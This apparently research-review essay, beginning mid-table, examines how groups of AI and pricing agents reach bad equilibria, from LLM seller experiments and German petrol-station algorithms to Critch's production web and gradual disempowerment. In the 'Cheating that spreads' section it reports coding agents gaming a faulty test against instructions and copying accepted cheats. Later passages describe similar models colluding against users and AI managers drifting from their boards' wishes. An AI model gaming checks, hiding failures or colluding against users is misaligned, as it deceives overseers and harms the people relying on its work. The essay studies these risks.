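| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
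| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low score can also result from high prices. The four GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

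Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Profits averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The most profitable combination was mixed, Gemini with Claude. Gemini sellers started with high prices, and both models largely stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, so prices stayed high. The threat of retaliation probably did not keep prices up, because in the later periods Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five.

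Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less profitable than the single-model average. But that market also included a GPT seller, and prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Lee did not test three different models without GPT, so the lower profits may not be due to variety.

Four of the all-Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, which was bad for both sellers and customers. Each seller earned about 0.034 per period by Lee's demand formula, less than half of the Nash profit and a sixth of what each would have earned if all had charged 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 2.05 alone would have earned about 0.46 in that period. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. It was not a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, and it lasted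 because none of the four copies tried the cut.

The outcome depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the base model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that in self-play, one way of deploying a model led to prices near the Nash level, while another could sustain higher prices.

### When everyone adopts the better tool

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when the algorithm is good. Two employers may each hire better by switching from their own judgement to a more accurate shared algorithm, yet hire worse as a pair once both have switched. Because they use the same ranking, both overlook an applicant it underrates, and whoever picks second must take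 the algorithm's second choice. If neither employer would gain by being the only one to switch back, they are in a shared bad equilibrium, much like the drivers in Braess's paradox who all take the new link.

Ballestero and colleagues give a numerical example of how screening applicants the same way can worsen hiring. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms together hire half of the applicants. Each firm's AI screener can focus on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative but have independent errors. If both screeners read CVs, 69 per cent of the people hired are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, the figure is 73 per cent, because a good applicant whose CV happens to be weak gets a second chance. Both firms reading CVs is not an equilibrium in this example, since either could raise its own figure to 73 per cent by switching.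 Two copies of one model might still make the same choice, for the same reason that copies named the same letter of the alphabet when they were rewarded for naming different ones.

The harm from monoculture may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

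### Conventions and majorities

Imitation can align agents that start out with different choices. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter within about 15 rounds, each made up of many pairings.

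Such a convention is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched letters on its own would lose points. All the letters were worth the same, so no convention was worse than another, but populations still favoured some letters. This happened even with models that showed no preference in their first game. With only two letters, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had just failed. A preference appeared only in the third game, when agents had a mixed record of successes and failures. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed which convention the group would adopt.

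De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the points. Each agent held one of two meaningless opinions. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. If m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

½(1 + tanh(βm))

for nearly every model. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. With β at 2, the next agent joins the majority with probability 69 per cent, so the majority tends to grow. With β at 0.5 the probability is only 55 per cent, so the majority tends to shrink. The turning point is β = 1, although full agreement in a large group takes a higher value.

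For most models, β fell as the group grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, since an agent can easily recognise a strong majority in a long list but not a weak one. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory, no reward and no right answer, so the study does not show that they can work together on a real task.

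Following the majority can also hold a group in a state that its members would not otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real opinions and added a term h for the model's own leaning:

½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a mild leaning towards the first opinion, but only 10 per cent of the group currently holds that opinion. Each agent that updates then chooses it with probability 6 per cent, so the minority shrinks even though every agent leans towards the minority's opinion. If h is 0.4, the probability is 17 per cent and the minority grows.

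In simulations with 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B and one contested pair of opinions, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same side. When about 45 of the 50 started on the other side, nearly all the groups stayed there. Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, but not on the rest. For example, groups that started out favouring fossil fuels always moved to renewable energy. Unlike the debates between language models, these runs map basins of attraction directly.

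### Cheating that spreads

The agents in those experiments gained nothing by holding one opinion rather than another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied imitation where the copied action did have an advantage. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

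When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the record probably also spread cheating by showing them code that worked.

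In the first round, a third of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents could therefore start cheating because they had all read the same sentence, and imitation could then spread the behaviour.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which one planted agent always cheated and each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12 per cent.

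If agents are scored on whether their code is accepted, cheating scores better whatever the others do, because honest code fails the faulty test. Exposure to cheating made agents more likely to choose this already higher-scoring action, which left anyone relying on the code worse off. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting.

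### Reasoning about a copy

Under evidential decision theory, a player in a prisoner's dilemma treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. If the partner makes the same choice with probability s, and the payoffs are those from the story of the two caps, the player expects 3s from cooperating and 4 − 3s from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above two-thirds. Under causal decision theory, the player ignores this evidence because its choice does not cause the partner's. It defects however similar the two players are, since defecting yields 1 more whatever the partner does.

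In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all but one defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but went back to defecting at higher scores.

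The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the group's. Some models treated the score as the probability of a matching choice, much as in the calculation above. But they largely ignored where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses, which do not help predict how a partner will act. A partner that defects can exploit a player that cooperates because of a meaningless score.

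When the score is informative, two copies can use this reasoning to escape the bad equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma without communicating. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players. The same reasoning would lead two sellers to keep their prices high, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties.

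## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and how large could the harm be?

It is harder to show that AI systems reached a bad equilibrium independently in a real market than in an experiment, where researchers can block messages between agents and record everything the agents do. Software used in real markets is usually secret, and its owners may talk to one another or buy from the same supplier. A real-world case is convincing only to the extent that there is evidence against both of these explanations.

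### German petrol stations

The best-documented case is the German petrol market, where stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied price data from 16,027 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. According to the trade press, AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in mid-2017.

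No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Typically, a station went from six price changes a day to nine, and its reaction time to a rival fell from 64 minutes to 54. This method identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which shifted in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the software arrived.

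Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the software's effect from only the part of adoption that a station's brand predicts. Head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt if others of its brand have, whatever its own circumstances. The method is sound unless the brands that promoted the software also did something else at the same time that raised margins.

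A station's margin, its price after tax minus the wholesale cost, averaged about 8.3 cents per litre without the software. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2021 draft.

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption (cents per litre) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopter with at least one rival | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
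| Two-station market, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station market, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopt: first six months | +0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopt: months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopt: after a year | +3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

When both stations in a two-station market adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by about 38 per cent. Pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. When only one station adopted, the market's average margin did not change measurably. Margins at the non-adopting stations showed no significant change either, so there is no sign that adopters gained at their rivals' expense.

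This contrast is hard to explain if the software only helped stations forecast demand or follow wholesale costs, because a lone adopter would then have gained too. Assad and colleagues also point to the stations with no local rival, whose average margins did not rise significantly. That comparison is weaker because the estimate for those stations has a range wide enough to include the whole 0.9-cent rise at other stations. The main result is also imprecise, because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters by the end of the period.

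Later versions changed some of the numbers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarises a version with four signs of adoption, including how strongly a station's prices react to crude oil costs and local weather. That version classed about 20 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 15 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the 2021 draft. In markets with two or three stations that all adopted, the rise was almost 40 per cent. A webinar announcement from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 per cent for the same comparison. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in the published paper by Assad and colleagues (2024), margins in these small markets still rise only if every station adopts.

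### What kept the margins high?

The stations' behaviour suggests that each had little reason to cut its price because the other would quickly follow. In markets where both stations adopted, the probability that one followed the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. There was no such increase for price rises. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive had been the cheaper one on about 10 per cent of days, and this practically stopped.

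Margins rose mostly after the first year. That delay fits gradual learning and counts against the idea that the algorithms were just bad at competing, in which case margins should have started high and then fallen. But the delay could also have occurred because suppliers updated their software or owners took a while to trust it.

Another explanation is that some sellers can change prices faster than others. MacKay and Brown collected prices from five large online retailers. Two could update prices within the hour, one daily and two only weekly. A slow retailer that expects a fast rival to respond to any price cut has less reason to make one. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (a 2022 law review article) argues that this can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion. This explanation probably doesn't fit the German case, though, because it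 predicts the highest margins where only one station has the software.

The German study cannot rule out that rival stations used the same pricing supplier, because Assad and colleagues did not know which software any station used. A shared supplier could coordinate two rivals' prices even if neither station knew. Harrington (2024) treats the case as one in which stations outsourced their pricing, and says that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. The company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there, although a German trade magazine had said its software was available.

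The outcome may also have been intended. Suppliers advertised that their products could help stations avoid price wars, so some owners may have bought the software partly for that reason. The study is good evidence that drivers paid more where pricing algorithms competed with each other. It is much weaker evidence that nothing coordinated the stations, although it contains no sign of messages or agreements between them.

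### Crawlers and market crashes

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing for data accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that resembled a deliberate attempt to overload the sites. The crawlers probably did not coordinate, since none of them can collect data from an offline site.

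The incentives look like those of the shared service. A company that slows its own crawler gets less data, and the site may still fail if the others don't slow down. But a single badly configured crawler can overload a small site on its own. To show that a failure came from a shared bad equilibrium, an investigator would need to know that several crawlers contributed and that none could have got more data by slowing down alone.

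There are older examples in finance of similar strategies acting at once. In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost large sums within a few days while the wider market moved much less. The usual explanation is that one or more funds sold quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that other funds with similar models also held. Those funds then sold to limit their losses, which pushed prices down further.

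This resembles the stag hunt. A fund does well to hold its shares if the others hold theirs, but does better to sell early if the others are selling. The funds kept their positions secret, so the explanation is a reconstruction. People managed these funds and could talk to their lenders and to one another, so communication is harder to rule out here than in a case between programs.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators traced the start to a large automated sell order whose pace depended on the volume of trading but not on the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts being sold and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the order sold faster. Hammond and colleagues cite research on the crash to support their warning that errors which are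 acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents.

At that speed the programs were almost certainly not following a joint plan, so coordination is a less likely explanation in this case than in the petrol study. But neither crash lasted. Prices partly rebounded within days in 2007 and within minutes in 2010, whereas the German margins were still high when the data ended.

### The production web

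The harm in these cases ranges from price increases of a few cents per litre to a week of losses for some investors. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a similar process could end in human extinction.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than one person to leave the group. The walk resembles an attractor in that small disturbances die out.

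In the main story, the process is competition between companies to produce more:

1. Several technology companies sell AI tools that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that adopt them make decisions and deals faster. The others fall behind, so nearly all companies automate.
3. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and become a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it.
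4. Their working objective is roughly to maximise production. Their exact objectives are opaque, because training shaped them to produce successful business practices.
5. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. People receive a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone is being harmed.
6. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their survival, they depend on them too heavily to stop them. Production eventually uses up or destroys resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

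Critch then varies the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of being left behind. Some countries regulate strictly but lose business to laxer ones, and either relent or become less important. The ending is the same each time, because competition removes whichever companies or countries slow down. On this view, making one company's AI safer would not be enough, since a less careful competitor could take its place. Critch recommends both making individual systems safer and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

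The argument depends heavily on the second step, and the petrol study gives that step little support. A station whose only local rival adopted the software did not see its margin fall, and by the end of 2018 no more than 40 per cent of stations in any of the five largest brands had adopted it. Competition was not forcing stations to automate quickly. But the study had no sales data, so it could not show whether non-adopters lost customers. Automating a whole company could also bring a far larger advantage than automating its prices.

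### Does the story need misaligned AI?

Critch presents the production web as a failure of the whole group, for which no single system is to blame. But in the fourth step, the companies' systems already do not pursue what their owners want. An AI manager that served its shareholders would also automate and trade, but it would use the proceeds for their benefit, warn them if the economy was heading towards their deaths, and make securing oxygen its most urgent task if oxygen was running short. On this reading, the catastrophe comes from an ordinary alignment failure repeated in many companies, and the way to prevent it is to make each system serve its own users.

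A defender of the story can answer that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. Suppose every board meets its AI manager each week to check that the manager's decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so one board makes them monthly and gains business. The others follow, and soon the first board considers dropping the meetings. Every board might prefer that all of them keep the weekly meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. This is a prisoner's dilemma between boards, and it can arise even if every system does what its board tells it. Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

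The reply is only partly convincing. A manager that keeps its board satisfied from week to week while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of a misaligned system, and a better-aligned manager would not need such frequent checks. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much it costs a company to stay under effective human control.

In a simple model, companies start at the same size and grow at a rate proportional to the share of income they reinvest. Most reinvest 99 per cent, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people's needs. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, that company has grown about 6,900-fold and is still a major company. If human oversight instead halved its growth rate, it would have grown only 100-fold and would be one-hundredth of the size of the others. Providing for people may be affordable for a very productive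 economy, but waiting for them to approve decisions may slow growth much more. Neither the petrol study nor the crashes provide a measurement of that slowdown.

Capable systems could also help their users escape the dilemma. A board could ask its AI manager to draft an agreement with other companies, predict what would happen without one and check that everyone kept to it. Governments could do the same. A small number of countries and companies control most of the world's advanced computing, which makes a bargain between them more plausible than one between thousands of firms. Their leaders would have a strong personal reason to agree if trustworthy systems predicted that they would die without an agreement.

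This gives alignment work a second benefit, because honest advice makes agreements easier. But the advice has to arrive before competition has removed the people who would act on it. It also has to concern a danger that leaders can recognise, but in Critch's story each step looks like ordinary economic success. Competition law could also get in the way, because companies that openly agreed to slow down might be accused of restraining trade.

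### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about governments and culture as well as the economy. They start from the claim that these systems serve people reasonably well today, but not automatically. People influence the systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought to function.

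People have implicit influence over governments and companies that depend on their work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly content. If it could get the same revenue by taxing automated companies, it would lose some of that reason, even if its constitution did not change. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and workers may leave a company that mistreats them. AI that replaces human work would weaken all these limits on governments and companies.

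Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would encourage the replacement, because a company or country that kept people in roles AI could fill more cheaply would be at a disadvantage. AI systems could also pursue existing incentives more effectively, including those that already reward harmful results. Losses in one area could cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could make them wealthier.

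People might at first lose only relative power, as their share of a growing economy shrinks while their standard of living still rises. Later they could lose absolute power too and become unable to secure even what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing control, and that people would eventually lose the means to reverse it. Aligning each system with its user would not be enough to prevent this, because users would still face pressure to hand over more decisions.

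The German case bears on one small part of this argument. Consumer choice is one explicit way people influence the economy, and it has less effect in a town where two stations match each other's price cuts within minutes. But the stations still needed drivers' money. None of the field cases tests the larger claim that institutions would stop serving people once they no longer needed human work, and no country has yet reached that point.

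### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but real societies contain groups that organise and fight when their interests are at risk. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. That decision depends partly on what people believe about AI, and the fear of losing power could set off a large political conflict long before the technology made that loss possible.

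This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it is less clear that the outcome would be better. Jedlička argues that a wider range of futures is possible, not that the outcome would be safe. Opposition also needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need them. Much therefore depends on whether people resist early, while they still have economic and political power.

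Some evidence suggests that people do not simply accept automated decisions. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithms did little to help collusion, because participants who could override them often did, and others undercut the algorithms' prices. This discourages further adoption. The experimenters note that real firms might adopt algorithms more readily if they believed them to be profitable. But one supplier of petrol-pricing software says that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners leave its default settings alone.

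Institutions respond too, most readily when the harm is sudden. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast. Harm that builds up slowly is harder to notice, and a remedy may not work as intended. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market after an antitrust settlement ended one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened because the firm could no longer react quickly to those prices. Its own prices became a kind of commitment, and margins rose.

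In Germany, an official advisory body said in 2018 that it needed more evidence before recommending changes to the law on pricing algorithms. By then, many petrol stations had been using pricing software for about a year. In 2023, Clark and Ershov were still urging competition authorities to find out which stations used which software.

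## What decides which outcome a group reaches, and how can it be changed?

The remedy for a shared bad equilibrium depends on whether the group has a better equilibrium available. Hunters who all hunt hare could all hunt stag instead, so the task is to move them to that equilibrium and keep them there. Users of an overloaded service have no better equilibrium, so someone has to change their payoffs or give them a way to make binding commitments.

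### Risk dominance

When a game has several equilibria, the outcome depends first on where the group starts. In the two-player stag hunt, only about 16 per cent of starting points lead to the stag equilibrium under the replicator equation. More lead to the hare equilibrium because it is safer, which game theorists measure by how much a player loses by switching while the other doesn't. A hunter who switches from hare to stag this way drops from 3 to 0, and one who switches from stag to hare drops from 4 to 3. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is called risk-dominant. Here that is hare, with a product of 9 (3 × 3) against 1 (1 × 1) for stag. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both hunters a higher payoff.

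Changing a payoff that nobody receives at either equilibrium can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Suppose a sponsor guarantees 2.5 to anyone who hunts stag alone. A hunter who deviates from the hare equilibrium now loses only 0.5, while one who deviates from the stag equilibrium still loses 1, so the stag equilibrium becomes risk-dominant. In a population that meets in random pairs, the initial share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread falls from 75 to 33 per cent. Once everyone hunts stag, the guarantee costs the sponsor nothing, but the sponsor must be able to check that anyone who claims the money did hunt stag.

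### Rare mistakes

Learners that occasionally choose at random do not stay in one equilibrium forever. Suppose ten hunters meet in random pairs. In every round, each hunter looks at how many of the ten hunted stag in the last round and chooses the better action for that number, but slips and takes the other action 1 per cent of the time. Hunting stag is better if at least eight of the ten did so in the last round. A group that hunts stag therefore switches to hare when three or more hunters slip in the same round, which happens about once in 8,800 rounds. Switching back takes eight or more slips in the same round, which happens about once in 230 trillion rounds.

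As slips become rarer, both waits grow, but the wait to leave hare hunting grows much faster, so the group spends almost all of its time hunting hare. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the group spends in it does not shrink to zero as slips become rarer. Here, only the hare outcome is stochastically stable.

A group can take so long to reach its long-run outcome that the outcome doesn't matter in practice. If each hunter made a mistake once in 1,000 choices, a group that began by hunting the stag would continue for more than eight million rounds on average. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) found a similar problem in games where each agent joins an activity only if enough of its neighbours have joined. Full participation can be stochastically stable, yet learners that make few random choices, or that give a lot of weight to old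 experience, get stuck in equilibria with partial participation. For example, if each agent has four neighbours and joins when at least two of them have, a closed ring of participants can sustain itself because each has two neighbours in the ring, while agents with fewer than two participating neighbours stay out. The number of such partial equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents.

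### A burst of exploration can move a group for good

Designers control how much their learners explore, and a temporary change can have a permanent effect. In the stag hunt with random pairing, smooth Q-learners have no stag attractor once the exploration rate T exceeds about 0.28. If a population explores very little and nearly all of it hunts stag, raising T to 0.3 for long enough reduces the share of stag hunters almost to zero. Lowering T again does not bring them back, because their share is now far below the 75 per cent needed for recovery.

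The change is abrupt. As T rises, the stag attractor and the border of its basin move towards each other until they meet and both disappear (a saddle-node bifurcation). Leonardos and Piliouras show that in two-player, two-action games where both agents prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by just one agent moves the pair to the risk-dominant equilibrium, where they stay after exploration ends.

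A burst of exploration can help or harm a pair of agents. In one game, the agents receive 1 each at one equilibrium, and 1.5 and 1.8 at the other. The better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so the burst moves a pair stuck at the worse one to the better one. In one version of the stag hunt, the same burst cuts each agent's payoff from 3 to 1.5. The loss can be much larger. Suppose two stag hunters get 100 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 99.5. An agent that switches alone loses 1 at the hare equilibrium but only 0.5 at the stag equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant and exploration takes the pair from 100 each to 1 each.

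When the two agents prefer different equilibria, the result depends on when and how much each explores. In a larger random potential game with ten actions per player, Leonardos and Piliouras started runs near each of the 100 combinations of actions. The runs first settled in different places, but after one cycle of exploration they all ended at the combination with the highest potential.

In these simple games, exploration therefore reliably moves a group from a bad equilibrium to a better one only if the better one is also risk-dominant. An engineer who resets one agent's exploration after a software update could also accidentally push a group out of a good equilibrium.

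### Slow updating changes the basins

Many learning systems move only part of the way towards each new estimate. Engineers do this to keep training stable, but it can also affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied two learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner remembers only whether both cooperated in the last round. It keeps its strategy fixed for a long batch of rounds while it estimates what each action is worth against the other's strategy. It then updates the values it uses to choose actions, moving them a fraction α of the way towards those estimates.

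For a range of settings, this game has two equilibria. In one, both learners always defect. In the other, both use a trigger strategy, cooperating if both cooperated last time and defecting otherwise. Changing α does not change the equilibria, but it changes which starting points lead to each one.

When one learner always defects and the other uses the trigger strategy, each learner's best response is to copy the other, so the first to switch decides the outcome. With full updates (α = 1), both switch at the same time and keep swapping strategies until a random delay lets one switch alone. The two equilibria are then equally likely.

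With small updates, the outcome depends on how strongly each learner's new estimates favour switching. Suppose each learner currently values its own strategy 1 unit above the alternative. The defector's new estimates put the alternative ahead by 3, and the trigger player's put it ahead by 1. If each update moves a learner's current values 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards its new estimates, the defector switches after 6 updates, before the trigger player reaches the 14 it would have needed, and the pair ends up cooperating.

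From a random start, full updates lead to the cooperative equilibrium with probability 1/4. Martucci and colleagues prove that with partial updates this probability is between 1/16 and 3/4. If mutual cooperation gives each learner 0.8 and mutual defection 0.5, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0, small updates raise the probability of cooperation to at least 34 per cent when the learners are very patient and rarely explore. But in most of the settings simulated with these payoffs, theory predicted that a pair starting with one strategy of each kind would cooperate less than half of the time. Slow updating strengthens whichever equilibrium the value estimates favour. If the learners are sellers, cooperation means high prices, so choosing small updates to stabilise training could cost their customers money.

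### When exploration never stops

Deployed systems often need to keep exploring because their environment may change. They then never settle permanently, so it is better to measure the share of time they spend in each pattern of behaviour. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated pairs of learners playing a prisoner's dilemma. The learners explored at a constant rate and remembered both players' last actions.

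The main alternative to mutual defection in the simulations is a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one player defects by chance, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating, so the mistake does little damage.

Learners leave a pattern when random fluctuations reverse the order of two value estimates, which is most likely where the estimates are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore find the smallest gap between estimates under each pattern and predict that the pattern whose smallest gap is larger will dominate. Suppose a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0 and mutual defection gives each player 0.1, with exploration at 10 per cent. By their formula, cooperation dominates if the discount factor is above 0.54 when mutual cooperation gives each player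 0.8, and above 0.85 when it gives 0.7. When it gives 0.6, no discount factor is high enough. Raising exploration to 20 per cent raises the 0.54 threshold to 0.71.

They tested this rule on 13,680 combinations of settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million periods. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5, the rule scored about 0.91. It was better at predicting whether mutual defection would take up less than half the time (about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation would take up at least half (0.6 to 0.7). In many rounds, only one learner cooperated. The rule is a heuristic that ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations, and it was less accurate for more patient learners.

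With enough exploration and fast enough learning, groups with very different starting points ended up spending nearly the same share of time in each outcome. With slow learning and little exploration, the starting point still mattered even after 200 million periods. The share of time also matters for measuring harm, because a price that is 4 cents too high for a quarter of the time costs a regular buyer as much as one that is always 1 cent too high.

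### Learners that explore when they do badly

The ten hunters made mistakes at the same rate whatever they earned. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) analyses learners that explore less when they are doing well. Each learner plays for a long period, called an epoch, using its current beliefs about the others, then tests those beliefs against what it observed. It draws new beliefs at random if the current ones fail the test, and still does so with a small probability ξ^v if they pass, where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and v rises with the learner's payoff.

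In the stag hunt, this rule reverses the earlier result. If v is the payoff per round and ξ is 0.01, a contented stag hunter changes its beliefs once in 100 million tests, and a contented hare hunter once in a million. One player's change can unsettle the whole group, because its new behaviour can make the other players' beliefs fail their tests too. The group therefore abandons hare hunting about 100 times as often as stag hunting. As ξ shrinks, the group spends almost all of its time hunting stag.

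Wang and Wu prove a general version of this. If all players use the same exploration rule, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible, because that player is the most likely to explore and unsettle the group. If one player explores more readily than the others at the same payoff, the stable outcomes shift in that player's favour.

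In a Cournot market, an outcome that is good for the worst-off seller has high prices. Wang and Wu prove that some learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome more profitable for the worst-off seller than the one-shot Nash equilibrium, provided that sellers are patient, remember enough and observe one another's output accurately enough. If the sellers are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn as a cartel producing equal amounts, even though none of them tries to maximise the group's profit.

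The shared service follows Cournot's equations, so ten users with this learning rule could each get a payoff of about 0.025 instead of 0.0083. Because the equations are the same, a rule that prevents overuse of a service can also raise prices in a market.

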